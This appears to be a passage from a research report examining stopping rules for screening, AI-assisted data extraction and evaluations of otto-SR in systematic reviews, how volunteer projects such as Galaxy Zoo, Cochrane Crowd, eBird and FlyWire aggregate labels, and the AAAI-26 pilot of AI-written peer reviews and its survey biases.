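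If the rule works as intended, teams that use it will stop too early in at most 5% of cases, however bad the ranking software is. Poor software only makes them read more. But the rule doesn't guarantee 95% recall in any particular review. It also applies only to studies that the database search returned and that the human screeners would have recognised as relevant.

The team repeats the test as it reads, which gives it many chances to stop too early by luck, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen didn't formally correct for this. It did little harm in their trials, where the rule missed its target in only 3.3% of runs. A variant treats the latest ranked abstracts as if they were a random sample. This should be cautious, because the software puts abstracts more likely to be relevant first. The variant missed the target in just under 1% of runs. But on average the random-sampling version saved only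 15% of the work, and the variant 17%.

Repke and colleagues compared 15 stopping methods. The table shows the results for four of them with a 95% recall target. The last column gives the share of the remaining records that people still had to read after they had already reached the target.

| Stopping method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Unnecessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
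| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Ranking scores with a confidence interval | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Curve fitted to the finds so far | 23% | 84% | 37% |
| Estimate from the first random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |

Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records did much worse, with an average recall of 34% across the run lengths tried. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only method that never stopped too early at any target. The method based on ranking scores sometimes stopped too early when the target was 80%.

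Müller-Hansen also helped write the evaluation, as its conflict-of-interest statement discloses. The code and simulation results are public, so others can check them. A bigger limitation is that Repke and colleagues left out sets with fewer than 1,000 records or very few relevant ones. Proving high recall takes the most reading when relevant records are sparse. They recommend early stopping only for larger reviews.

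Some researchers doubt that recall is the right target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping when the studies already read contain enough information for a decision. In tests on reviews of diagnostic tests, their two methods greatly reduced the reading, and the conclusions still matched those from all the evidence in most cases. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) goes further and weighs the cost of more reading against the expected benefit to the decision the review will inform. Stopping this way makes sense for an urgent question with one main outcome. It seems risky for a standard review, because the conclusions sometimes differed from those based on all the evidence, and later readers may want to use the review to answer a question about side effects that the stopping rule didn't take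 into account.

A team can also rank the abstracts and still read all of them. Callaghan and colleagues point out that other team members can then start on the full texts early, or the team can switch from two screeners to one when relevant abstracts become rare.

### Data extraction with and without AI

The best comparison of AI-assisted and human-only data extraction is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), which took place within six systematic reviews that were already under way. People extracted data from 63 studies in the traditional way. Separately, versions of Claude from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data, and a person verified the result. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced each entry then assessed the 9,341 data items.

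| | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also took a median of 41 minutes less per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues had difficulty tracking time consistently.

The two-point lead in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published confidence intervals extend only about 0.6 points either side, which assumes that all 9,341 items are independent. But each study contributed about 148 items, and a badly reported study makes many of them hard to extract. Even a correlation of 0.05 between items from the same study would make the intervals almost three times as wide. The results still support the useful claim that AI-assisted extraction was faster and about as accurate.

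The two methods gave the same answer for only 77.2% of the items and disagreed on the other 22.8%. Their error rates were 9% and 11%, so errors can explain disagreement on at most 20% of items. The methods must therefore have disagreed on at least 2.8% of items where the adjudicators accepted both answers. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether two entries match was partly subjective.

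Most errors in both groups were missing items, and language models working without a person have the same weakness. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), a test of data extraction for meta-analysis, every model had high precision but left out key information. Customised prompts raised recall by up to 15%. Omissions are a particular problem when a person only verifies the AI's entries. Checking each entry against the paper reveals wrong numbers but not missing results, so the verifier also has to search the paper for results the AI left out.

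Reviewers can protect their first judgment by extracting the data before they see the AI's output, but this saves no time. Two people did this for *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a systematic review, working independently and then using Claude's output as a cross-check. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose a compromise in which one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and a second person reconciles the two versions. In their test, the two tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and a combined measure, and 4% of the extracted data was made up. The gold standard was two people's extraction, so a tool would have lost points for correctly contradicting them.

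### Who settles the disagreements?

The most ambitious test so far is of otto-SR, which uses a chain of language-model steps to screen studies, extract their data and assess their risk of bias. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao (2025) reported that otto-SR had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 work-years. The revised version of the paper describes four tests, and the people who decided which answers were correct were not the same in all four.

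| Task | Material | otto-SR | People | Who decided what was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records, 5 reviews | Recall 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Recall 81.7%, specificity 98.1% | The original reviewers |
| Data extraction | 4,495 items, 7 reviews | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 79.7% | Blinded adjudicators |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies, 12 reviews | Agreement 0.74–0.98 | Not tested | Blinded adjudicators |
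| Full update | 146,276 records, 12 reviews | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies | Two people per discrepancy |

A small example shows how much the last column can change the results. Suppose 100 studies belong in a review. The original team included 80 of them, plus 5 that don't belong. An AI system includes 75 of those 80, none of those 5, and 15 of the 20 that the team missed.

| Who decides what is right | AI recall | AI precision | Team recall | Team precision |
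|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original team | 88% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Adjudicators who see only the disagreements | 95% | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| Someone who knows all 100 | 90% | 100% | 80% | 94% |

If the AI is graded against the original team's decisions, the team's mistakes count against the AI, and the AI can never score higher than the team. Adjudicators can find either one wrong. But if they review only disagreements, they leave out the five studies that both the AI and the team missed, which overstates recall for both.

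In otto-SR's screening test, the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts counted as correct, so the system's false alarms (up to about 680 records) may include relevant studies that the reviewers missed. The 81.7% for people comes from graduate-level researchers held to the same standard. They were presumably new to the topics, so the figure may be too low for an experienced team. The reference standard also has a more general weakness, because, as *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* warns, manual screening probably contains errors caused by fatigue and by screeners who include too much. The same must be true of the old reviews on which Repke and colleagues tested their stopping rules.

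The results for data extraction are more convincing, because blinded adjudicators had first corrected the original reviews. The agreement figures for risk of bias are less convincing, because they use AC2, a weighted version of the AC1 coefficient. Both coefficients can be high simply because most studies get the same rating.

In the full update, two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews. They found that the system had wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. With the additional studies, the combined result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original authors' searches, so not all of the gap between 114 and 64 reflects mistakes by the original authors. Any study that both otto-SR and the original authors missed would not have shown up as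 a discrepancy.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on their own reviews because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system was still not publicly available as of 2026.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

In November 2025, Cochrane issued a joint position on AI with three other organisations that set standards for evidence reviews: the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (based at the University of Adelaide) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) permits the use of AI but holds the people who write a review ultimately responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI. Flemyng and colleagues also worry that commercial interests often drive the development of AI tools, and that developers often haven't validated their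 tools properly or disclosed enough about the tools' limitations.

The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for everyone involved in evidence reviews, from authors to software developers. According to Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, the joint statement expects authors to justify their use of AI, report it openly, keep it under human oversight, and make sure it doesn't compromise the review's rigour. Developers should document their tools' limitations and possible biases.

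The three RAISE papers cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating AI tools, and choosing and using them. More than 30 people from evidence organisations around the world wrote the papers, after an online survey with 164 responses. It is hard to decide how much evidence a tool needs, and a presentation on RAISE published by the National Academies lists what counts as "acceptable validation" among its questions for discussion.

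Cochrane has been more cautious about stopping screening early than many of its authors. Callaghan and colleagues noted in 2024 that version 6.4 of Cochrane's handbook described priority screening but didn't recommend stopping early. Callaghan's group wants authors to state a recall target and how confident they are of having reached it. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined reviews from Cochrane, Campbell and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, and found 96 in which software had excluded records that no person had read. Of these, 57 gave no stopping criterion, and only seven discussed the biases or limitations of excluding records this way. Cochrane reviews omitted the criterion most often, about 70% of the time, while every such review from Environmental Evidence stated one.

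## How do volunteer projects turn many labels into reliable data?

Several projects spread scientific judgments over hundreds or thousands of people. Cochrane Crowd supplies volunteers for some of Cochrane's screening, Galaxy Zoo asks the public to classify galaxies by shape, eBird collects birdwatchers' sightings, and FlyWire had people correct a computer-made map of a fly's brain. Software does part of the judging in all four, so their organisers have years of experience dividing work between people and machines.

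| | Galaxy Zoo | Cochrane Crowd | eBird | FlyWire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One galaxy image | One title and abstract | One species count | One correction to a neuron |
| Entry test | None | 20 practice records | None | Practice edits that a coordinator checks |
| People per item | 40, or about 14 with the machine's help | Four who agree | One | One, and others can change the result |
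| Machine's part | Removes plain galaxies early | Removes unlikely records | Flags unusual counts | Draws the first map |
| Who settles hard cases | Astronomers, for rare objects only | Experienced screeners | Regional bird experts | Expert proofreaders |

### What majority voting can and can't fix

The simplest form of aggregation, or turning several people's labels into one answer, is a majority vote. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that at least three of them are right is

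$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) = 0.942.$$

The three terms are the chances that all five, exactly four and exactly three people are right. With 21 such people, the majority is right 99.9% of the time.

This only works if people's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that one item in ten misleads everyone, perhaps because an abstract describes an ordinary comparison in words that suggest a randomized trial. If each person is right on 89% of the other items, individual accuracy is still 80%.

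| People voting | Majority right, unrelated mistakes | Majority right, 10% of items mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | 89.9% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 90.0% |

More votes cannot raise the accuracy above 90%. The misleading items are also hard to find, because everyone gives the same wrong answer and a unanimous vote looks the most reliable.

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, describe a program that FlyWire uses to predict the chemical messenger at each synapse (a junction between two neurons). The program is right for 87% of synapses. Since they assume that each neuron uses only one messenger, they take the majority prediction across all of a neuron's outgoing synapses. If the errors were unrelated, the majority of just 11 synapses would be right 99.9% of the time. Neurons in the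 map have about 390 outgoing synapses on average, yet the majority prediction is right for only 94% of neurons. The program must therefore get most of the synapses wrong in some neurons. Taking the majority answer after asking one language model the same question many times probably has the same weakness.

### Many labels for each item

Galaxy Zoo relies on repeated labels more than the other projects do. Volunteers look at an image and answer a series of questions, starting with whether the galaxy is smooth, has features such as spiral arms, or isn't a galaxy at all. They can read a tutorial and a field guide, but they don't have to log in. *Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent round in which volunteers classified 47,347 images between October 2022 and May 2023. At least 40 people saw each of the first 16,671 images. The team then trained a program called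 Zoobot on the volunteers' answers and used it to reduce the work on the remaining images.

Zoobot predicts how volunteers would vote. When it was 90% confident that fewer than 20% of them would see features in a galaxy, the project stopped showing them that image. The team retrained Zoobot every week on the latest answers, and an image could return to the volunteers if the prediction changed. Zoobot retired 78% of the second batch early, so the average image in that batch needed only 14 people. (Pearson and colleagues count almost four million classifications in total. They presumably mean answers to single questions, because 40 people per image in the first batch and 14 in the second come to only about 1.1 million.)

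However, Zoobot's rule kept some of the most valuable images from volunteers. They were looking for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy, often into an arc. Zoobot made no predictions about lenses, so it could retire an image of one just because the galaxy looked smooth. Near the end of the project, the team put 22,587 images that volunteers hadn't fully classified into a phone app and asked only whether each contained a lens. Ten people judged each image, or six if all of them said no. More than a third of the lenses that the whole project found, 21 of 57, turned up only in this recheck of images that Zoobot had set aside.

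Experts made the final decisions on possible lenses. Volunteers suggested more than 1,000, including duplicates. Pearson removed the obvious mistakes, which left 122 candidates. Specialists then examined these using images from the Euclid space telescope and kept 57, although they gave 27 of them the lowest of three grades.

For ordinary galaxies, the project publishes the share of volunteers who gave each answer, and nobody settles their disagreements. For 21% of the images, no answer to the opening question received more than half of the votes. Pearson and colleagues don't compare these shares with experts' classifications, so their accuracy figures describe only how well Zoobot matches the volunteers. Zoobot matched them every time on the opening question, but this result covers only images that at least 40 people had classified and on which more than 80% of them agreed. Zoobot had also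 trained on the same images.

The volunteers share at least one error that more votes can't remove. Distant galaxies look blurred, so people tend to call them smooth even if they have spiral arms. Earlier rounds of Galaxy Zoo used a statistical correction for distance. Pearson and colleagues didn't, partly because they had no usable distance estimate for about a fifth of the galaxies. Their labels therefore describe what a galaxy looks like in the image, which may differ from its true shape.

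Volunteers' labels now also train models for much larger surveys. According to *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): From images to multiwavelength catalogues* (2025), the version of Zoobot in Euclid's processing software was first trained on over 100 million volunteer votes covering 820,000 images. A campaign in August 2024 added 1.56 million labels for Euclid's own images. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): First visual morphology catalogue* (2025), which also covers a newer generation of models, credits 9,976 volunteers with 2.9 million annotations.

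### Four people who agree, or an expert

In Cochrane Crowd's main task, volunteers decide whether a title and abstract report a randomized trial or something close to one. Noel-Storr (2019) explains in *Working with a new kind of team* that newcomers practise on 20 records and then answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for real ones. An answer is accepted if four people in a row independently give the same "yes" or "no". If they disagree or someone answers "unsure", the record goes to a resolver, a more experienced screener. Volunteers who have classified 1,000 records with very high accuracy and few "unsure" answers become experts for that task, and the records they classify need fewer labels.

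This rule is much stricter than a majority vote. If each volunteer is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all four are right on 81% of the records. Nearly all the others go to a resolver, and all four volunteers are wrong on only one record in 160,000.

The predicted number of hard cases is about right. Noel-Storr, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of Cochrane Crowd found that crowdsourcing produced accurate results*, report that between 16.6% and 19.7% of records needed an expert, depending on the task. But the crowd makes more errors than the calculation predicts. To measure accuracy, Noel-Storr and colleagues asked experienced screeners to classify one month's 6,041 records outside the system. The crowd had missed four trials and wrongly accepted 58 other records, which gives a recall of 99.1% and a specificity of 99.0%. These percentages imply that the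 month contained about 440 trials, so the crowd missed about one in 110. The published counts don't show whether some abstracts misled all four volunteers, so that no resolver saw them, or whether the resolvers made the mistakes.

The recall estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only four missed trials. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 97.7% to 99.8%, so the crowd could be missing between one trial in 400 and one in 44.

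A program removes obvious rejects before volunteers see them. *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a version that excluded every record with less than a 10% predicted probability of being a trial. By 2019, according to Noel-Storr, a program trained on the volunteers' own labels was handling around 70% of incoming records. Noel-Storr and colleagues report that by 2021, 18,897 people had joined Cochrane Crowd, processed just over a million records and helped to identify 178,437 reports of trials. Checking the crowd's decisions can't reveal trials that the program removed earlier, so the records it removed need a separate check.

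The 99.1% recall also depends on a clear question. Noel-Storr warns that this approach won't work well for subjective questions. The approach was less accurate when volunteers had to decide whether a study might belong in a particular review. *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews* gives the counts for four urgent reviews, combined in the table below. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* covers the review with only five practice records.

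| Task | Recall | Specificity | Kept records that belonged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a randomized trial? | 99.1% | 99.0% | About 88% |
| Might it belong in one of four COVID-19 reviews? | 96.3% | 72.5% | 2.6% |
| Might it belong in the social anxiety review? | 89% | 96% | 16% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because very few of the records belonged in the reviews. The COVID-19 volunteers missed only four of 109 eligible studies and removed about 72% of the records, which would greatly help a team short of time. But someone still had to read about 4,000 records to find the other 105 eligible studies.

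### One label and a check for each item

eBird can't have 40 people judge a sighting, because the bird has usually gone. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which launched the project in 2002, therefore checks whether each record is plausible. Birdwatchers submit a list of the species they saw, usually with counts, and details of how they watched. *eBird* explains that experts set a maximum count for each species in each region and month. When a record exceeds the limit, eBird immediately asks the observer to check it. If the observer confirms it, one of the project's regional experts reviews it and can ask for details.

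*Taking a 'Big Data' approach to data quality* reports that the filters flag about 5% of observations and that the project marks about half of those as invalid. More than 950 experts reviewed over 3.5 million observations in 2014, or about ten a day each. An earlier paper, *eBird*, gives 3.5 million as the total for all years until then, so the 2014 figure may be a mix-up. The database had passed 800 million observations by 2021, according to *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species*.

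If the experts are usually right, the filters are good at finding doubtful records. But if someone mistakes one common sparrow for another in a month when both are around, the record looks plausible and no expert will review it. The rejection rate of about 2.5% therefore isn't an estimate of the share of observations that are wrong. To estimate that, experts would also have to examine some of the unflagged records, many of which have no photograph or recording.

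FlyWire keeps its raw images, and its proofreaders edit a shared map rather than vote. Software had divided electron microscope images of a fly's brain into neurons, sometimes joining two neurons or cutting one into pieces. Proofreaders fixed these mistakes on the map, where anyone with editing rights could change the result later. They marked a neuron as complete when it was ready for analysis. If it then changed a lot and nobody marked it as complete again, the project could flag it for review.

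Newcomers to FlyWire practised in a "sandbox", a full copy of the map where mistakes did no harm, and a coordinator tested them before they could edit the real one. FlyWire later added view-only access. Professional proofreaders trained further on an average of more than 200 neurons each, and trainers compared their results with known answers.

The finished map contains 139,255 neurons and took 3,013,513 edits. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that this was 33 years of full-time work, at an average of 79 seconds per edit. Paid teams rather than volunteers proofread most of the map, though research groups corrected neurons they wanted to study and the project invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online brain-mapping game. A smaller, fully professional team can do a similar job. For *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 29 experts spent an estimated 44 years of working time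 on a male fly's brain and nerve cord, a larger volume than FlyWire's.

To measure accuracy, expert proofreaders rechecked 826 random neurons. The project mixed these with 3,106 pieces that it had selected for signs of trouble, and the experts didn't know which were which. Compared with the corrected versions, the original neurons had an average F1 score of 99.2%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a single figure,

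$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The experts started from the existing map, so they may have overlooked some of the same errors as the original proofreaders. The score also measures volume, which gives more weight to a neuron's thick branches. Most of the sites where neurons receive signals are on thin twigs, which proofreaders mostly left alone, and only 44.7% of these sites belong to a proofread neuron. The map can therefore be 99.2% accurate by volume and still lack more than half of the inputs. Dorkenwald and colleagues report both figures. They count two neurons as connected only if the software finds at least five synapses between them. This threshold acts as another kind of vote, and it works best when the software's mistakes are unrelated.

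Proofreaders also have to decide when to stop. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking simple measures of the whole network, which settle predictably as proofreading continues. A team can do this without knowing the right answers. However, the measures could also settle because proofreaders don't notice the remaining errors, so they are better for judging when more of the same work has become pointless than for judging how accurate the map is.

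### Estimating each person's reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless judges equally. Weighting them by accuracy would be better. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both the right answers and each judge's accuracy from the labels alone.

Their method gives each person $k$ a set of error rates. Let $\pi^{(k)}_{tl}$ be the probability that this person answers $l$ when the true answer is $t$. Separate rates for each true answer matter because a lenient judge may recognise every valid criticism but also accept most invalid ones. If $p_t$ is the share of items whose true answer is $t$, and $l_{ik}$ is person $k$'s answer for item $i$, then

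$$P(T_i = t) \propto p_t \prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{t\,l_{ik}}, \qquad \pi^{(k)}_{tl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,l_{ik}=l} P(T_i=t)}{\sum_i P(T_i=t)}.$$

The left formula estimates the true answers from the error rates, and the right formula updates the error rates from the estimated answers. A computer usually starts with the majority's answers and alternates between the formulas until the estimates stop changing.

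Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each judge whether the same 100 criticisms are valid. For simplicity, assume that half are valid and that each person is equally accurate on valid and invalid ones.

| Pattern | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 39 |
| Only Ana disagrees | 15 |
| Only Ben disagrees | 19 |
| Only Cara disagrees | 27 |

Ana sides with the majority on 85 of the 100 criticisms, Ben on 81 and Cara on 73, so the method starts with estimated accuracies of 85%, 81% and 73%. At these rates, Ana has a 33% chance of being right when the other two disagree with her. The method uses that probability to recalculate everyone's accuracy, and repeats the process until the estimates settle at 90% for Ana, 70% for Ben and 60% for Cara. Ana now has a 72% chance of being right when the other two disagree with her, so the method accepts her answer on the 15 criticisms where they do. If the final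 estimates are right, this gives 90 correct labels on average, compared with 83 for the majority vote.

The pairs' agreement rates show where these numbers come from. Ana and Ben agree on 66 criticisms, Ana and Cara on 58, and Ben and Cara on 54. In this simplified case, two people with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree at a rate $r$ that satisfies

$$2r - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% fit all three pairs exactly. Error rates of 90%, 70% and 60% would fit equally well, so the method starts from the majority. With real data, 100 criticisms would give only rough estimates.

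Like the majority vote, the method fails when people share mistakes. If Ben copies all of Cara's answers, the two agree on every criticism, while Ana agrees with them on 58. The method then estimates that Ben and Cara are always right and that Ana is right 58% of the time. Only 60% of its labels are correct, but it assigns them all full certainty. Test items with known answers would expose the mistake.

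Galaxy Zoo has used a simpler kind of weighting. In some earlier rounds, the project reduced a volunteer's weight if their average agreement with others, $\bar{k}$, was below 0.6:

$$w = \min\left(1, (\bar{k}/0.6)^{8.5}\right).$$

An average of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.21. In practice, the formula mostly removed a few people who kept choosing "star or artifact", probably because that answer took them straight to the next image. By the round that Pearson and colleagues describe, the form had been changed so that this answer led to another question, and nobody behaved this way anymore. The formula would have reduced the weight of only 0.8% of the logged-in volunteers, so the team didn't use it.

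### What carries over to judging scientific criticism

A review item is already a small unit of work. Volunteers do best when each unit comes with one answerable question, which is another reason to ask about a criticism's truth, clarity and significance separately. But small units save less time here than in Galaxy Zoo because a scientist has to read the paper first. It is therefore more efficient to give one person all of a paper's criticisms than to divide them among several people.

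Test items would also work well in scientific review. An editor could mix in criticisms that specialists have already settled, including false ones that a quotation from the manuscript disproves. These would train new judges, measure their accuracy and reveal mistakes that a whole group shares. But judging twenty practice criticisms from several papers would take far longer than judging twenty abstracts, so an editor would probably choose papers that the judges already know.

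Graded permissions are also useful, but people who judge criticism can't earn them the way Cochrane's volunteers do. The 45 scientists in the audit by Kim, Yoon and colleagues made an average of 86 judgments each, while Cochrane Crowd requires 1,000 before it calls someone an expert. Permissions would have to depend on a short test and on a person's field. A graduate student who passes the test might be allowed to check whether something is really missing from a paper, but not to rate how much the omission matters.

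Sending disagreements to an expert would be practical for some questions. The audit's figures suggest that if every disagreement between two judges went to a third, 14% of the criticisms would need a third judge for correctness, slightly less than Cochrane Crowd's share, and 40% would need one for significance. Sending cases to the right expert matters as much as how many are sent. eBird assigns cases by region, and a journal could do so by subfield. *Eyewire II* describes specialised teams of domain experts who produce the reference labels for a map of the mouse retina.

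eBird also has a less obvious feature worth copying. Birdwatchers state whether their list includes every species they noticed, and the researchers behind *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* used only complete lists, because a missing species then means that the observer didn't detect it. A scientist who checks an AI review could similarly record which parts of the paper they examined. If they report no errors in the statistics, an editor could then tell whether they found none or never looked.

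Majority votes and the Dawid–Skene method suit questions with a right answer. Judgments of significance often don't have one, and Dawid–Skene would treat a thoughtful minority view as a mistake. For these judgments, it is better to publish the share of votes, as Galaxy Zoo does. An editor learns more from "two of three specialists considered this essential" than from a single label. Similarly, when people name neurons in FlyWire, a neuron can have several annotations, and the contributors' names are visible, so anyone who finds a disagreement can ask them about it.

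The number of people is the hardest part to copy. Collecting four verdicts on each of the audit's 2,960 criticisms would take about 1,400 hours at the original pace, and some subfields may not have four suitable people available. Those who are available have often trained together and share assumptions, so their mistakes are more likely to be related. The Dawid–Skene method wouldn't help with the audit's existing data either, because no criticism had more than two judges. The method needs at least three per item to estimate everyone's error rates. Two judges who each say "correct" or "incorrect" produce only three independent counts, which aren't enough to estimate the method's five unknown numbers.

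Research groups that needed particular neurons did some of the work of correcting them in FlyWire. In scientific review, a paper's authors have the most reason to read a review closely. They know the work well but also have a stake in the verdict.

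## What happens when a whole research community judges AI reviews?

A paper's authors and reviewers have already read it, so they can judge an AI review much faster than a newcomer. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, asked both groups about the AI reviews of its 2026 submissions. Elsewhere, volunteers check errors that AI systems flag in published papers, and outsiders have corrected exam questions that experts wrote to test AI. Such efforts can cover more material than a panel like the 45 scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' audit, but their organisers have less control over who answers and why.

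### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 committee members to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one review for each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. It finished in under 24 hours and cost less than $1 per paper. OpenAI, whose GPT-5 model wrote the reviews, donated the computing credits.

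The system first converted each PDF into text that preserved equations and tables, because the model had misread them in early trials. It then examined the paper in five stages:

- story: does the evidence support the main claim?
- presentation: is the paper clear and well organised?
- evaluations: are the experiments and comparisons adequate?
- correctness: do the equations, proofs and tables hold up?
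- significance: how does the work compare with published research?

The model could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Its instructions prohibited scores and recommendations.

People did little to check whether the criticisms were true. Biswas and colleagues inspected early output from the first 30% of papers before processing the rest. A second model then searched the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and details that revealed the authors' identities. People inspected the reviews it flagged, but the model didn't have the papers, so it couldn't detect false criticisms. Biswas and colleagues also ran the 1,356 citations in 100 random reviews through a detection service and looked up the ten it flagged.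 Only one was wrong, and it gave the wrong venue for a real paper. Invented references were therefore very rare, although a reviewer can cite a real paper for something it doesn't contain.

Each AI review was visibly labeled and appeared beside at least two human reviews in the first of two rounds. It didn't replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members and area chairs could use it to help decide which papers advanced to the second round, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

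Every review, human or AI, came with an optional questionnaire for authors and committee members. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Nine statements appeared in the questionnaires for both kinds of review. The table gives the published differences in average rating for eight of them, with a plus sign where AI reviews did better.

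| Statement about the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Made technical errors | −0.22 |
| Overemphasized minor issues | −0.38 |

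AI reviews also did better on the ninth statement, which was apparently that the review accurately conveyed the paper's significance and impact. This is surprising, because the most frequent complaint in the 320 usable written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Other complaints were that the reviews were too long or showed shallow knowledge of the field.

When asked about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it had raised important points the human reviews had omitted, and 37.6% disagreed.

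The complaint about minor issues doesn't match the audit by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, in which scientists gave the highest significance rating to AI criticisms more often than to human ones. The mismatch may arise because the audit's AI reviews were short, which left little room for nitpicking.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in accepted papers from the previous year's conference. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt without the separate stages. It did best on correctness errors (76%) and worst on significance errors (45%). The significance stage had found 53% of the latter, so the system dropped some when it compiled its final review. But two people examined 35 of the planted errors and agreed on only 22 that a reviewer ought to raise, so many of the errors the system missed may have been harmless.

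### Who answered, and what they stood to gain

The survey drew 5,834 responses.

| Respondents | About AI reviews | About human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

Biswas and colleagues don't report response rates for these roles, but the counts set upper limits. Authors commented on the AI reviews of at most 575 papers, or 2.5% of the total. Committee members of all ranks sent 2,759 responses, so at most about 10% of members took part, and fewer if some filled in several questionnaires.

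Because such a small share of people responded, a modest difference in willingness to answer could change the result. If people who found the AI reviews useful were 2.7 times as likely to respond as people who didn't, the two groups would be the same size in the whole community. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people annoyed by the reviews were more likely to respond. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge self-selection but don't correct for it. The large number of responses reduces random error but not this bias. A better survey would pick 200 papers at random and send their authors reminders until nearly all had answered. This would estimate the share of authors who found the AI review useful to within about 7 percentage points.

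The mix of respondents can also distort the overall averages, which give every response equal weight. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated the thoroughness of every review 0 and committee members rated it 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, although nobody preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group, which avoids this problem, and found a stronger preference for AI among authors than among committee members. The mix therefore does not fully explain the preference, but it makes the sizes of the differences in the first table unreliable.

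Authors had personal reasons to prefer the AI reviews. Human reviewers' judgments could get a paper rejected, while the AI review contained no score or recommendation. Authors whose papers failed in the first round received the questionnaire with the rejection, so they may not have judged the human reviewers fairly. Biswas and colleagues split authors' ratings of thoroughness by whether the paper was accepted, and the AI reviews were rated higher in both groups. Disappointment therefore can't fully explain the preference, but this check covers only one of the nine statements. Authors might also like AI reviews less if the reviews came with scores.

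Still, authors are well placed to notice when a review misreads their paper. Their ratings would be more useful if the questionnaire asked them to identify the false criticism and quote the passage that disproves it, because an outsider could then check the complaint.

The visible labels may have influenced everyone. Some people are impressed that a machine can review a paper at all, and others object on principle. Of the respondents, 57.8% said they had expected AI reviews to be useful, close to the 53.9% who found them useful. Their expectations may have influenced their verdict, or, because they answered both questions after seeing a review, their verdict may have changed their memory of what they expected. A conference can hardly hide from authors that a machine reviewed their work, but it could give volunteers unlabelled reviews of an earlier year's papers and test whether the preference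 holds.

### Errors in published papers

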